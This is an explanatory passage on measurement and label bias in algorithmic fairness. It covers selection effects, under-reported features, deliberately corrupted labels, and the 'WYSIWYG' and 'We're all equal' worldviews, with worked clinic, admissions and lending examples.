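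In a numerical example from Borsboom and colleagues, everyone is suitable, so the only possible mistake is to reject someone. People have an ability of either 1 or 2, and suitability and passing the test both require a level of 0. Random error makes about 16 per cent of people at level 1 fail, and about 2 per cent of those at level 2. If 80 per cent of a group is at level 1, the test wrongly rejects 0.8 × 16 + 0.2 × 2, or about 13 per cent of the group. If only 20 per cent is at level 1, it wrongly rejects about 5 per cent. People of equal ability have the same chance of being rejected in either group, but the first group has a higher overall rate because more of its members are near the pass mark, where mistakes are common. Borsboom and colleagues identify this as a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every subgroup disappears or reverses when the subgroups are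 combined.

Recording errors can have a large effect on group outcomes. In one simulation, two groups differed in average ability by one standard deviation, and the candidates with the top 5 or 25 per cent of all test scores were accepted. Sensitivity differed between the groups by 5 to 10 percentage points, and precision by as much as 20 points when the test was less reliable.

*Measurement Invariance, Selection Invariance, and Fair Selection Revisited* (Heesen and Romeijn, 2022) corrects part of the 2008 paper, which had two inequalities backwards for groups that differ in spread. It also shows that the conflict still holds, and holds more generally, without requiring normal distributions or a linear relation between ability and score. The conflict arises whenever abler people always have a better chance of acceptance and the two groups' distributions have the same shape, from a broad family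 that includes the normal, but differ in average or spread.

A strictly yes-or-no construct avoids the problem because there are no borderline cases for one group to have more of. But many outcomes that researchers code as 0 or 1, including diabetes, are defined by a cut-off on a continuous scale, so a difference in miss rates does not by itself show that doctors treat the groups differently. Borsboom and colleagues recommend making tests more precise near the cut-off, which in a clinic would mean better tests for borderline patients. Setting different pass marks for different groups could also even out the errors, but it would treat equally able people differently. Howard Wainer, a statistician whom they quote, accepts using group information for diagnosis, where accuracy is the aim, but not when people are competing for places.

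### Under-reported features

A model can also treat groups differently when the outcomes on file are accurate but some of the features are not. An American county may have detailed records of mental health treatment for people on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, and none for people with private insurance. A privately insured patient who has had treatment then has a zero on file, just like someone who has had none. Akpinar, Lipton and Chouldechova (2024) analyse such records in *The Impact of Differential Feature Under-reporting on Algorithmic Fairness*.

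In their model, the outcome is a linear function of the true features, and one recorded feature equals either its true value or zero. The chance of a false zero depends on the group. During training, false zeros weaken the link between the feature and the outcome, so the trained model gives the feature too little weight and shifts weight to other features that correlate with it. When the trained model makes predictions, false zeros also change the scores of the people whose data contain them. If the feature raises risk, their scores are usually too low.

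Akpinar and colleagues measure the result with the excess selection rate, which is the share of a group that a model selects using the recorded features minus the share it would select using the true ones, with the total number of people selected held fixed. They prove that this rate can be positive or negative. Suppose the true features follow the same normal distribution in every group and the model selects only the highest scores. If all the features raise the outcome and none are negatively correlated, the model selects too few people from the group with more missing data. It selects too many only if some features have strong enough negative correlations, as visits to a paediatrician and visits to a doctor for adults might.

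In practice, models usually selected too few people from the group with missing data. Akpinar and colleagues took census data on income and replaced up to 90 per cent of one group's entries for education or working hours with zeros. The model selected fewer people from that group, whichever group it was. Hiding previous convictions in the COMPAS data had the same effect. Akpinar and colleagues also used a county's birth records to predict which newborns child protective services would remove from their families within three years. When they set the behavioural health data of mothers outside Medicaid to zero, the model selected Medicaid families about 10 per cent more often. The full effect of missing data may be larger, because the original records probably already lacked some of this information.

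Deleting the affected feature for everyone is not a reliable remedy. Without the behavioural health data, the disparity between Medicaid and other families reversed, and the model selected Black families considerably more often when its overall selection rate was below about 7 per cent. Whether selection hurts a family depends on what it leads to, which in the programme this model imitates is an offer of voluntary support.

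### Features that predict being recorded

Adding an accurate feature can also make a model worse at predicting the true outcome. This happens when the feature is more strongly related to who gets recorded than to who has the outcome. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, give the example of two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If neighbourhood has little effect on offending, this person has probably committed fewer offences, because offences there are more likely to lead to arrest. The person is therefore less likely to offend again, but may be more likely to be rearrested. A model trained on arrests would raise this person's score because of the neighbourhood, when it should lower it.

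Let Z be the additional feature and X the features already in the model. If the fuller model's prediction is linear in Z, leaving out Z reduces the average squared error for the true outcome whenever

Cov(Y\*, Z ∣ X) and Cov(Y, Z ∣ X) have opposite signs.

The condition holds when, among people with the same X, higher values of Z go with more recorded outcomes but fewer true ones, or the reverse. Using Z then moves each prediction closer to the record and, on average, further from the truth. An analyst can calculate the covariance of Z with Y from the data, but needs an assumption or a separate measurement to find its covariance with Y\*. If the record differs from the truth only by independent random noise, the usual advice to include every available feature is sound.

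Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models using data on 25,918 felony arrests in a large American county. One used age and past arrests, and the other also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed area. Since they didn't know who had reoffended, they simulated true reoffending under a range of assumptions. The simpler model predicted the simulated reoffending better when people from heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and record, while the fuller model did better when they were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. They couldn't tell from the arrest data which assumption was right.

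The medical example has a more direct measure of need. Models trained on a synthetic copy of American patient records predicted medical costs, and the highest-scoring patients were enrolled in a programme of extra care. One model had 128 predictors that described current health, and the other had 150, including past costs, age, sex and race. At every programme size, the smaller model selected more Black patients and more patients who had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. Dropping features therefore helped here, although it caused new disparities in the county birth records example. Both results depend on how the dropped features relate to the true outcome and to the record.

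### Selection and the odds

When the record leaves some people out altogether, the effect is easiest to express in odds, which are the probability of an outcome divided by the probability of its absence. Favier and colleagues assume that a person's chance of entering the data depends only on the true outcome and the group. If the recorded outcomes are otherwise correct, then for each group

recorded odds = true odds × P(E = 1 ∣ Y\* = 1, A) / P(E = 1 ∣ Y\* = 0, A).

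In the earlier example of a group where 90 per cent of the ill and 60 per cent of the healthy visit the clinic, the factor is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. It raises the odds of illness from 0.25 to 0.375, which raises the rate from 20 to about 27 per cent. If the ill and the healthy are equally likely to visit, the factor is 1 and the rate stays correct, even if few of them visit.

The same factor applies to people whatever their features. It turns a risk of 40 per cent into one of 50 per cent, but leaves risks of 0 and 100 per cent unchanged. Missed diagnoses instead multiply the probability itself. With a miss rate of 50 per cent, even a patient who is certain to be ill has a recorded risk of only 50 per cent.

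Favier and colleagues suggest that selection may have contributed to a Dutch scandal in which the tax administration falsely accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. The data behind its risk model relied heavily on tips from citizens. If people were quicker to report foreign nationals than Dutch nationals for the same conduct, foreign nationals who had committed fraud would be over-represented in the data. This explanation is plausible, but they do not demonstrate it.

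Selection can also make a correct model appear to violate demographic parity. Suppose that in each of two groups, half of the people have a 40 per cent risk of illness and the other half have none. In one group, everyone is equally likely to visit the clinic, so a model that gives the true risks predicts an average of 20 per cent for its patients. In the other, 90 per cent of the ill and 60 per cent of the healthy visit. Out of 1,000 members, 360 at-risk people and 300 others enter the clinic's records, and the same model predicts an average of about 22 per cent. Forcing this gap to zero would make the model's risk estimates wrong. Favier and colleagues prove that such a gap generally remains, however much data there is, when selection favours positive outcomes in one group and not in the other.

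### Deliberately corrupted labels

Researchers can observe these distortions directly by corrupting labels they trust. Ceccon and colleagues did this for eight combinations of dataset and group, changing up to 100 per cent of the disadvantaged group's positive training labels to negative. They trained each model ten times, using logistic regression for tabular data and neural networks for medical images. They also measured how well the other features predicted group membership, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

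| Data and groups | How well other features reveal the group | Gap in true positive rates, no labels changed | 20% changed | 100% changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, men and women | 0.998 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Income, men and women | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| COMPAS, white and Black defendants | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Employment, white people and others | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

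The gap grew sharply for the X-rays and for income, while the changes for COMPAS and employment were not statistically significant. The difference seems to come from whether the other features reveal a person's group. If they do, a model can learn that women rarely have positive labels and apply this to women alone. If they do not, false negatives in one group lower the model's predictions for everybody. In the employment data, the advantaged group's true positive rate also fell, so the gap stayed small while the model became worse for both groups. Removing features that revealed sex from the income data weakened the effect of the changed labels.

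Changing labels did far more damage than removing people. When Ceccon and colleagues removed every woman from the income training data, the gap rose to 0.21, the same as when they kept all the women but changed 20 per cent of the women's positive labels. For most other datasets, removing the disadvantaged group made little difference. Ceccon and colleagues conclude that, with even mildly biased labels, leaving the group out of the training data may be better than including it. The evidence for this is weak, since most differences were small compared with the variation between training runs. The original labels may also contain errors, so the experiments measure only the effect of the added bias.

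*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* adds an evaluation against the corrupted labels. Each of its 30,000 photographs has a mask marking the areas a model should learn to find. The researchers left the men's masks unchanged and trimmed the edges of the masks for a share of the women, ranging from 0 to 100 per cent. They then trained a network on the resulting masks.

With half of the women's masks altered, the measured accuracy gap between men and women, scored against the altered masks, was about twice the true gap, scored against the clean ones. With three quarters altered, the measured gap was slightly smaller, but the true gap had roughly tripled to 17.0 points. When all of the women's masks were too small, the true gap reached 21.0 points.

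The fall probably occurred because the network had learned the error. When half of the masks are too small, no single way of outlining women matches both kinds of mask, so the network always scores badly against the labels. When most are too small, it can match most of the labels by outlining every woman too tightly. It then resembles the clinic's copy of the files, which passes the audit but misses half of the illness in Group 2.

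The kind of error also matters. When the researchers enlarged half of the women's masks instead of shrinking them, the measured gap was 8.3 points, but the true gap was only 1.7.

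## Assumptions that connect the record to the truth

Under unequal diagnosis, 10 per cent of Group 2 has diabetes according to the clinic's files. An analyst who sees only the files has one equation for the group, p = f + (1 − m − f) × p\*, where p is the recorded rate. The other three quantities are unknown: the true rate p\*, the share of cases missed m, and the share of healthy patients misdiagnosed f. The recorded 10 per cent fits a true rate of 10 per cent with perfect records, 20 per cent with half the cases missed, or 2 per cent with about 8 per cent of healthy patients misdiagnosed. Friedler and colleagues conclude that the analyst has to assume something about the construct, its link to the record, or both. They call such an assumption a worldview and describe the two they think most fairness methods depend on.

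### Two worldviews

"What you see is what you get", or WYSIWYG, is the assumption that the record matches the construct. "We're all equal", or WAE, is the assumption that the construct has the same distribution in every group. Yeom and Tschantz (2021), in *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews*, write the two for outcomes as

WYSIWYG: Y\* = Y

WAE: Y\* ⊥ A.

Friedler and colleagues originally defined these assumptions for features and allowed small departures from them. Their WYSIWYG requires distortion to be small, where distortion is the largest change in the distance between any two people from the construct space to the observed space. A test that takes ten points off everybody satisfies this version because it leaves those distances unchanged, but it fails the stricter Y\* = Y. Their WAE requires the distance between any two groups in the construct space to be small.

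The "we're all equal" (WAE) assumption has two readings. The factual reading is that the groups really are alike. The moral reading is that the groups may differ, but a decision maker should treat them as alike because the differences come from circumstances outside people's control, such as the local school. Both readings use the same mathematics, but better measurement could refute only the factual one.

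WYSIWYG restricts the observation model and WAE restricts the construct model, so they can hold or fail in any combination.

| Clinic | True rates | Recorded rates | WYSIWYG | WAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal illness, accurate files | 20% and 20% | 20% and 20% | Holds | Holds |
| Unequal illness, accurate files | 20% and 25% | 20% and 25% | Holds | Fails |
| Equal illness, unequal diagnosis | 20% and 20% | 16% and 10% | Fails | Holds |
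| Unequal illness, unequal diagnosis | 20% and 25% | 16% and 12.5% | Fails | Fails |

If both worldviews hold, the recorded rates must be equal, so a recorded gap too large to be chance means at least one worldview is false. Dunkelau and Duong (2022), in *Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction*, treat the worldviews as contradictory because they consider only data with a gap. But a gap does not show which worldview is false, and both could be.

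### What follows from each worldview

Friedler and colleagues call a decision process fair if people who are close together in the construct space get decisions that are close together. Suppose a college predicts applicants' later grades from their test scores, with ability, scores and predictions all on a 100-point scale. The guarantee of fairness has two premises:

- The scores distort the distances between applicants by at most δ, which is WYSIWYG.
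- The prediction rule distorts the distances between scores by at most δ′, so it treats similar records similarly.

If the test distorts distances between applicants by up to δ and the prediction rule distorts them by up to δ′, two applicants whose abilities differ by ε get predictions that differ by at most ε + δ + δ′. For example, if their abilities differ by 2 points and the distortions are at most 3 and 1 points, their predictions differ by at most 6 points. The proof simply adds the three terms. As written, the WYSIWYG axiom requires only that some low-distortion mapping from construct to record exist, but the proof works only if the actual recording process is such a mapping.

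The guarantee covers predictions but not admissions, because two yes-or-no decisions are either the same (distance 0) or different (distance 1). With a pass mark of 70, applicants who score 69.9 and 70.1 get opposite decisions. Friedler and colleagues prove that every rule treats some similar people differently in this way unless it gives everyone the same answer. Their proof assumes that there can be people arbitrarily close to any boundary. If every applicant scored below 60 or above 80, a pass mark of 70 would not separate any similar applicants. A lottery in which the chance of admission rises smoothly with the score would also avoid the problem. The earlier definition of fairness by Dwork and colleagues, which inspired this one, allows such lotteries by comparing people's chances of each outcome.

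For groups, the goal is what Friedler and colleagues call non-discrimination, a low group skew between the construct space and the decision space. Again there are two premises:

- The groups are within a small distance ε of each other in the construct space, which is WAE.
- The decision rule equalises the groups, so that their decisions are within a small distance ε′ of each other.

The group skew is then at most max(ε, ε′) / s, where s is the size of the random movements that keep the skew defined. This bound does not depend on the record, so it holds however badly the test measures ability and whoever gets the good decisions within each group. For example, a college that drew lots within each group would satisfy it.

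If WAE is false, equalising the groups can discriminate. In Friedler and colleagues' counterexample, two groups truly differ and the record exaggerates the difference. For example, if average ability is 70 in Group 1 and 60 in Group 2, and the test scores everyone in Group 2 ten points below their ability, the average scores are 70 and 50.

| What the college does | Gap it acts on | Result |
|---|---|---|
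| Adds 20 points in Group 2, to equalise the averages | 0 | A Group 2 applicant with ability 60 ranks above a Group 1 applicant with ability 65 |
| Uses the scores as they are | 20 | A Group 2 applicant with ability 70 ranks below a Group 1 applicant with ability 65 |
| Adds 10 points in Group 2 | 10 | Applicants rank by ability |

Equalising discriminates against Group 1, and using the raw scores discriminates against Group 2 by the same ten points. The college could choose the right correction only if it already knew the true gap.

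Friedler and colleagues conclude by pairing treating similar people similarly with WYSIWYG, and treating groups equally with the belief that the record is structurally biased. Their counterexample shows that, even when the record is biased, treating groups equally avoids discrimination only if the groups are also equal, or nearly so, in the construct.

### Disparity amplification

Group skew is hard to calculate and to interpret. Yeom and Tschantz use a simpler quantity. For yes-or-no outcomes, a model shows disparity amplification if the gap in its decisions is larger than the gap in true outcomes:

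|P(Ŷ = 1 ∣ A = 0) − P(Ŷ = 1 ∣ A = 1)| > |P(Y\* = 1 ∣ A = 0) − P(Y\* = 1 ∣ A = 1)|.

Researchers usually can't test for this directly, because it involves Y\*. Yeom and Tschantz use it to sort testable criteria. They say a worldview motivates a criterion if, under that worldview, every model that satisfies the criterion avoids disparity amplification and every perfect model satisfies the criterion. The table gives their results when only one of the worldviews holds. Predictive parity is their name for equal predictive values.

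| Criterion | Only WAE holds | Only WYSIWYG holds |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Motivated | Avoids amplification but rules out a perfect model |
| Equalised odds | Allows amplification | Motivated |
| Predictive parity | Allows amplification | Allows amplification |
| Calibration by group | Allows amplification once a threshold turns scores into decisions | The same |

The clinic's first model illustrates the row for equalised odds. It flags 75 per cent of patients on file as ill and 12.5 per cent of those on file as healthy, in two groups with recorded rates of 20 and 40 per cent. Under equalised odds,

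decision gap = |true positive rate − false positive rate| × recorded gap,

which here is 0.625 × 20 = 12.5 points. If the files are accurate, the true gap is 20 points and the model does not amplify it. If the groups are in fact equally ill, the true gap is zero and the whole 12.5 points is amplification.

Demographic parity cannot amplify the true gap between two groups, because it makes the gap in decisions zero. But it limits accuracy, which Yeom and Tschantz measure as the average of the two groups' accuracies so that the larger group does not count for more. They prove that accuracy under demographic parity can be at most 1 minus half the true gap. If 20 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of the other are ill, a model that flags equal shares of both groups can be at most 90 per cent accurate.

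Predictive parity places no useful limit on the decision gap. With the same two groups and accurate files, a model could flag almost everyone in the sicker group and almost nobody in the healthier one. About 40 per cent of flagged patients and 20 per cent of unflagged patients would be ill. If the few flagged patients in the healthier group and the few unflagged patients in the sicker group were ill at these same rates, the model would satisfy predictive parity with a decision gap of nearly 100 points.

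If the record is accurate, calibration keeps each group's average score in line with its true rate of positive outcomes, but acceptance rates can still differ from the true rates. Yeom and Tschantz give an example in which half of each group has the positive outcome. Everyone in the first group scores 0.5. In the second, about 98 per cent score 0.51 and the rest, none of whom has the positive outcome, score 0. Both sets of scores are calibrated, but a threshold of 0.505 accepts about 98 per cent of the second group and none of the first, even though the positive outcome is equally common in both.

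In *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, Binns (2019) also pairs WAE with demographic parity, but he pairs WYSIWYG with calibration, because a calibrated model is unlikely to pass over an applicant for a less qualified one. The two pairings of WYSIWYG are meant to prevent different harms. Binns's choice has a practical advantage because models are never perfect, and the best imperfect scores are calibrated but generally violate equalised odds. The case for equalised odds depends on treating the size of the decision gap as the main concern.

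Disparity amplification does not capture every harm. Yeom and Tschantz describe a model that is right about everyone in one group and wrong about everyone in the other. If half of each group is positive, the model accepts half of each and so amplifies no disparity. The definition also compares only the sizes of gaps, not their directions. In the clinic with unequal illness and unequal diagnosis, a model that copies the files flags 16 per cent of Group 1 and 12.5 per cent of Group 2. Its gap of 3.5 points is smaller than the true gap of 5, so it does not count as amplification, even though the model flags more people in the healthier group. Yeom and Tschantz also accept that amplification is not always unfair, since a larger gap may be justified if it benefits an oppressed group and corrects a historical wrong.

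### Positions in between

Yeom and Tschantz think that neither worldview is likely to hold exactly in practice. In an earlier version of their paper, *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory* (2018), they define a family of intermediate positions, the α-hybrid worldviews, in which

true gap = α × recorded gap, with α between 0 and 1.

At α = 0 this is WAE. WYSIWYG implies α = 1, but α = 1 does not imply WYSIWYG, because the gaps can match even when many individual records are wrong. The corresponding α-disparity test requires the decision gap to be at most α times the recorded gap. If α is correct, every model that passes avoids disparity amplification, and every perfect model passes.

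Suppose the recorded gap is 20 points and the correct value of α is 0.5, so the true gap is 10 points. An analyst who sets α at 0.1 allows a decision gap of only 2 points and limits accuracy to 96 per cent. An analyst who sets it at 0.9 allows a gap of 18 points, 8 more than the true outcomes justify.

For an intermediate case, Yeom and Tschantz consider a university that records success as graduation within six years. Some groups may have more students who take longer but still succeed, which would make the recorded gap larger than the true one. They suggest settling α through "social research and public dialogue".

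A decision maker who picks an α between 0 and 1 assumes that the recorded gap is at least as large as the true one. In the clinic with equal diagnosis and unequal illness, the true gap was 20 points and the recorded gap was 13, which would need an α of about 1.5. When both illness and diagnosis were unequal, the recorded gap was in the wrong direction. This assumption may be plausible for arrests, but it is wrong for an illness that doctors underdiagnose in the sicker group.

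### Two meanings of "We're all equal"

Favier and colleagues use the name "We're All Equal" for a different assumption. They also use "statistical parity" for an assumption about the true outcomes, while many authors use it for a criterion for decisions.

| Statement | Name in Friedler and colleagues, and in Yeom and Tschantz | Name in Favier and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Y\* ⊥ A | We're all equal | Statistical parity |
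| Y\* ⊥ A ∣ X | None | We're All Equal |

Under Y\* ⊥ A ∣ X, two job candidates with the same qualifications are equally likely to be suitable, whatever their group. The groups' overall rates can still differ. If, in both groups, 60 per cent of candidates with a degree and 30 per cent of those without one are suitable, the group with the larger share of degree holders has a higher true rate.

The difference affects what the data can rule out. Favier and colleagues combine each assumption with label bias in which errors depend only on the true outcome and the group. They show that some records are incompatible with the combination, using an invented set of job candidates as an example.

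| Highest degree | Men with a positive label | Women with a positive label |
|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's | 0 of 10 | 0 of 20 |
| Master's | 24 of 32 (75%) | 4 of 8 (50%) |
| Doctorate | 21 of 21 (100%) | 6 of 9 (67%) |
| All | 45 of 63 (71%) | 10 of 37 (27%) |

Suppose these shares are exact. The men's records must then be correct, and the men's true rate is 71 per cent. If the records had missed some suitable men, no category of men could have a recorded rate of 100 per cent, and if they had recorded some unsuitable men as suitable, no category could have a rate of zero. By the same reasoning, the women's records contain no false positives, and they miss at most a third of suitable women, because 67 per cent of women with doctorates have a positive label. The women's true rate is therefore at most 27 / (2/3), or about 41 per cent, so it cannot equal the men's. But the women's recorded rate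 is two thirds of the men's at every degree level, so men and women with the same degree could be equally likely to be suitable, with the records missing a third of suitable women.

This kind of test works only if the rates are known exactly for every kind of person and the errors do not depend on features. Passing it shows only that an assumption is possible, and many different error rates usually remain compatible with that assumption. If the distortion comes from selection instead of wrong labels, no record can rule out equal true rates.

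### One admissions decision

Binns uses college admissions to show how the choice of worldview changes a decision. A college concludes that adversity lowers one group's SAT scores by an average of 100 points, so it counts a 1500 from that group the same as a 1600 from the other. Suppose the groups' average scores differ by this same 100 points, and an applicant from the lower-scoring group with 1500 is competing for the last place with an applicant from the higher-scoring group with 1550.

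Under WYSIWYG, the applicant with 1550 is stronger and gets the place. Under WAE, the whole 100-point gap between the groups comes from bias in the record, so the college raises the other applicant's score from 1500 to 1600 and admits that applicant instead. If a fraction α of the gap is real, the correction is 100 × (1 − α) points. The decision changes at α = 0.5, so to fill this place the college needs to know only whether more than half of the gap is real.

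Adding 100 points to every score in the group assumes that adversity lowered each member's score by the same amount. WAE doesn't imply this, because it concerns whole groups. If adversity lowered half the members' scores by 200 points and didn't affect the others', the college would still underrate the first half and would overrate the second.

Binns argues that the disagreement in such a case is between worldviews, not between individual and group fairness. Each worldview has a version of both. A college that trusts the scores can compare individuals by raw score or require calibration in each group. A college that attributes the gap to injustice can compare individuals by adjusted score or require demographic parity. The applicant with 1550 can justifiably complain of losing to someone with a lower score only if the adjustment is mistaken. The argument is convincing, and it corrects the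 impression from Friedler and colleagues' theorems that comparing individuals fits only the WYSIWYG worldview.

Binns treats his two assumptions as equivalent to WYSIWYG and WAE, which is less convincing. Adversity can lower a score through the test itself, as with the exam passage about sailing, or through students' preparation, as with the missing reading lessons. If adversity works through preparation, the adjustment depends on the moral reading of WAE. The college might still be right to make the adjustment, but it should then expect some of the students it admits to need extra teaching.

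The choice of assumption also depends on what the college wants to know. Dunkelau and Duong consider models that predict which students need help. They argue for WYSIWYG and equalised odds, even though grading may be biased, because a student's final average follows from the grades already on file. If a master's programme requires a certain average, a student with unfairly low grades is still at risk of missing it. The argument holds if the construct is the official average, which the record matches by definition, but not if the construct is what students have learned. The argument also conflicts with their own account of the construct space, which contains the grades students would have received without discrimination.

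### Extreme assumptions and hidden ones

Critics can object that both worldviews are extremes chosen for convenience. The survey *Fairness in Ranking* (2021) calls them extreme cases, and few people would claim that arrest records are perfect or that illness is exactly as common in every group. Friedler and colleagues themselves observe that people who suspect a biased record often adopt WAE because they know so little about the construct. That lack of knowledge makes the assumption useful but is not evidence that it is true.

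Friedler and colleagues defend the worldviews by arguing that methods already depend on such premises without stating them. In their review of earlier work, they found that methods that aim for equal acceptance rates rely on WAE. Another method, a fairness test, adds noise to one group's labels and counts an algorithm as fair if it can recover the originals. This test relies on WYSIWYG, because recovering the original labels is desirable only if they were right. A doctor or criminologist can dispute a stated premise much more easily than a line of code that minimises a gap.

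This reply is a reason to state the premises, but not to choose either extreme. It also attributes assumptions to some methods that their users need not hold. An employer may want equal hiring rates so that its staff represent the local population, without believing that applicants from every group are equally qualified. Yeom and Tschantz recognise that no construct defined for individuals can express a goal of this kind. For decisions that do aim at a true outcome, Binns holds that some contestable assumption is unavoidable, and that an institution that cannot defend one may have to decide against using a model at all.

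## Unfairness in the true outcomes and in the choice of what to measure

Accurate data can still reflect unfairness in the outcomes themselves. To separate this problem from recording errors, suppose the data contained everyone's true outcome. Any difference that remained between groups would belong to the construct model, and correcting the data could not remove it.

Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) apply this test to crime in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*. Perfect measurements of crime would be free of statistical bias but not of moral bias, because crime rates also reflect an unequal society and its decisions about what counts as a crime. Suresh and Guttag give an example in which measurement is hardly an issue. In 2018, women ran 5 per cent of the large American companies in the Fortune 500. An image search for "CEO" that showed 5 per cent women would match the facts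 but might reinforce a stereotype. Google changed its results to show more women.

A single gap can come partly from recording errors and partly from real differences in outcomes. *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2021) discusses a lending example from Binns that resembles Baumann's. Women's repayment records may be worse than men's because lenders overlooked men's late payments, or because more women are single parents and find repayment harder. Suppose the files show that 90 of 100 men and 80 of 100 women paid on time, but lenders overlooked late payments by four of those 90 men. Accurate records would reduce the gap from 10 percentage points to 6, and the remaining 6 would need another remedy, such as cheaper childcare.

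Perfect recording can also reveal or widen a gap, as it would in the clinic whose sicker group looked healthier on file.

### Responses to a gap that remains

The cause of a gap matters in law. European Union law prohibits discrimination but allows positive action, such as some quotas, only under strict conditions. *The Neutrality Fallacy* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2024) argues that correcting biased measurements is a way to avoid discrimination. If recruiters have underrated women, an employer who corrects the ratings gives women no advantage over equally able men.

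Reducing a real difference in qualifications is harder to defend, even if past injustice caused it. In *Kalanke*, the EU's Court of Justice ruled against giving women automatic priority over equally qualified men. In *Abrahamsson*, it rejected a university policy that allowed a sufficiently qualified woman to be hired over a better-qualified man. If recording errors account for 4 points of a 10-point gap in qualifications, an employer who closes the whole gap is correcting an error for 4 points and may be taking positive action for the other 6. Weerts and colleagues stress that the data alone cannot show how much of a gap is error and how much is real.

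Nor does the perfect-recording test determine what anyone owes to the worse-off group. Kuppler, Kern and colleagues (2021), in *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making*, recommend separating the prediction from the decision based on it. In their example, an employment agency predicts who will still be out of work in six months and has a limited number of places on support programmes. Different theories of justice would give the places to different people:

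| Principle | Who gets a place |
|---|---|
| Strict equality | Everyone, in the end, gets equal support |
| Desert | People who have contributed more to public welfare or, on another view, historically marginalised groups |
| Sufficiency | People whose resources are below a set minimum |
| Priority | People in the greatest hardship first |
| Equality of opportunity | Equally eligible people have the same real chance |

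An accurate forecast is compatible with all five. If the agency instead lowered the predicted risk for a disadvantaged group to make the groups look alike, it could hide the people who would get help under sufficiency and priority.

### Potential, ability and life's bias

Hertweck and colleagues ask when past injustice justifies demographic parity, or equal selection rates. They divide a person's path to a decision into stages:

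potential → realised abilities → record → decision.

Potential is what a person is born able to become, and realised abilities are what the person can do when the decision is made. Hertweck and colleagues use the term "life's bias" for the differences in schools, family income, connections and other circumstances that lead people with the same potential to develop different abilities. Measurement bias arises later, when those abilities are recorded.

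Under this division, "we're all equal" can be either of two factual claims, that groups have equal potential or that they have equal abilities. One, both or neither may be true. If abilities are the construct, Friedler and colleagues' formal assumption is about abilities. Hertweck and colleagues read Friedler and colleagues' paper as recommending equal selection rates exactly when abilities are equal and the record is biased.

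They then suggest responsibility as the moral reason behind that rule. Applicants do not control errors in their records, so it is unfair for those errors to count against them. But applicants do not control the families or neighbourhoods they were born into either. If responsibility is a reason to correct measurement bias, it also seems to be a reason to correct life's bias.

Some of life's bias may be just, however, and theories of justice disagree about how much. Luck egalitarians object to inequalities that people are not responsible for, but not to those that result from free choices. John Rawls's theory permits inequalities that reflect natural talent and motivation, as long as social class at birth does not influence them and institutions give the least advantaged the best prospects possible. Some philosophers hold that reading bedtime stories to children is never unjust, even if it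 is more common in some cultures and gives their children an advantage, but luck egalitarians disagree.

With these qualifications, the rule becomes: require equal selection rates if and only if the groups have equal potential and there is either measurement bias or unjust life's bias. If the record is accurate, the condition reduces to a worldview that Hertweck and colleagues call "We're All Equal But There Is Injustice", or WAEBI:

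equal potential + unjust life's bias.

For example, two groups may have the same potential to become good salespeople, but members of one have less money and take odd jobs instead of unpaid internships. By the time they apply for sales jobs, they are less qualified, and their CVs accurately show it. Under the WAEBI rule, a company should still hire from both groups at the same rate.

### Counterexamples to the rule

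Hertweck and colleagues find the rule plausible but reject it. In their first counterexample, every child has the same inherent risk of a severe congenital disorder, but discrimination has forced mothers in one group to live near polluting factories, which raises their children's risk. They specify in a footnote that potential is fixed at conception, so pollution during pregnancy counts as life's bias. A treatment during pregnancy prevents the disorder but causes regular migraines, and a perfect test identifies who needs it.

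Suppose that 30 of 1,000 pregnancies in the polluted area and 10 of 1,000 elsewhere need treatment. Treating 20 in each group would leave ten children with the disorder and expose ten others to migraines for no benefit. Treating exactly those who need it gives nobody a reason to complain about the decision. Equal selection rates would therefore be wrong in this case, even though WAEBI holds.

Hertweck and colleagues' other counterexample is a case where they think two groups should have equal rates even though neither has been wronged. After a flood, a model sends rescue drones where they are likely to save the most people. One group lives mostly in the dense city and the other mostly in the suburbs, because both mildly prefer to live near their own members. City residents are ten times as likely to be rescued. Hertweck and colleagues argue that everyone has an equal claim to rescue, so the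 groups should have equal chances of it. They accept that a rescue service should balance equal chances against the number of lives saved, and they consider this example less decisive than the first.

They also consider the objection that the medical case is unusual because the treatment harms people who do not need it. They reply that a university place can harm a student who is not ready for it, and early release can harm a prisoner who reoffends and returns with a worse record. This reply is only partly convincing, because a capable applicant who narrowly misses a job would have benefited from having it, and may reasonably complain that they would have been hired but for an unjust childhood. The medical case refutes WAEBI as a universal rule but does not settle whether WAEBI should guide competitions for scarce places.

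Another objection is that efficiency alone gives the fair answer in the medical case. Hertweck and colleagues respond that a theory should explain why efficiency and fairness coincide there. They suggest looking at how decisions distribute benefits and harms, as well as at what caused the groups to differ. The WAEBI rule is also hard to apply because nobody can observe potential at conception, which makes its first condition even harder to check than equality in the true outcomes.

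### A boundary that moves with the construct

The result of the perfect-recording test depends on what the record is supposed to measure. In the earlier schooling example, 60 of 100 students in one group had a reading skill, compared with 40 of 100 in the group with fewer lessons. The exam recorded 54 and 36 students as having it. Suppose that 60 students in each group would have had the skill with equal lessons, and that 80 in each group were born with the potential to acquire it.

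| Construct | True rates | Miss rates | Gap under perfect recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill at the time of application | 60% and 40% | 10% and 10% | 20 points |
| Skill the student would have had with equal lessons | 60% and 60% | 10% and 40% | None |
| Potential at birth | 80% and 80% | 32.5% and 55% | None |

The missing lessons cause a true difference in the first row and a recording error in the other two.

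Friedler and colleagues connect this choice to the economist John Roemer's question of when in a person's development society should level the playing field, and when it should start holding people accountable for their own efforts. A college that does not hold applicants accountable for their schooling has a reason to choose one of the lower rows, but it would then need different evidence. A better exam could check who has the skill now, but estimating who would have had it with equal lessons requires knowing what effect the lessons have.

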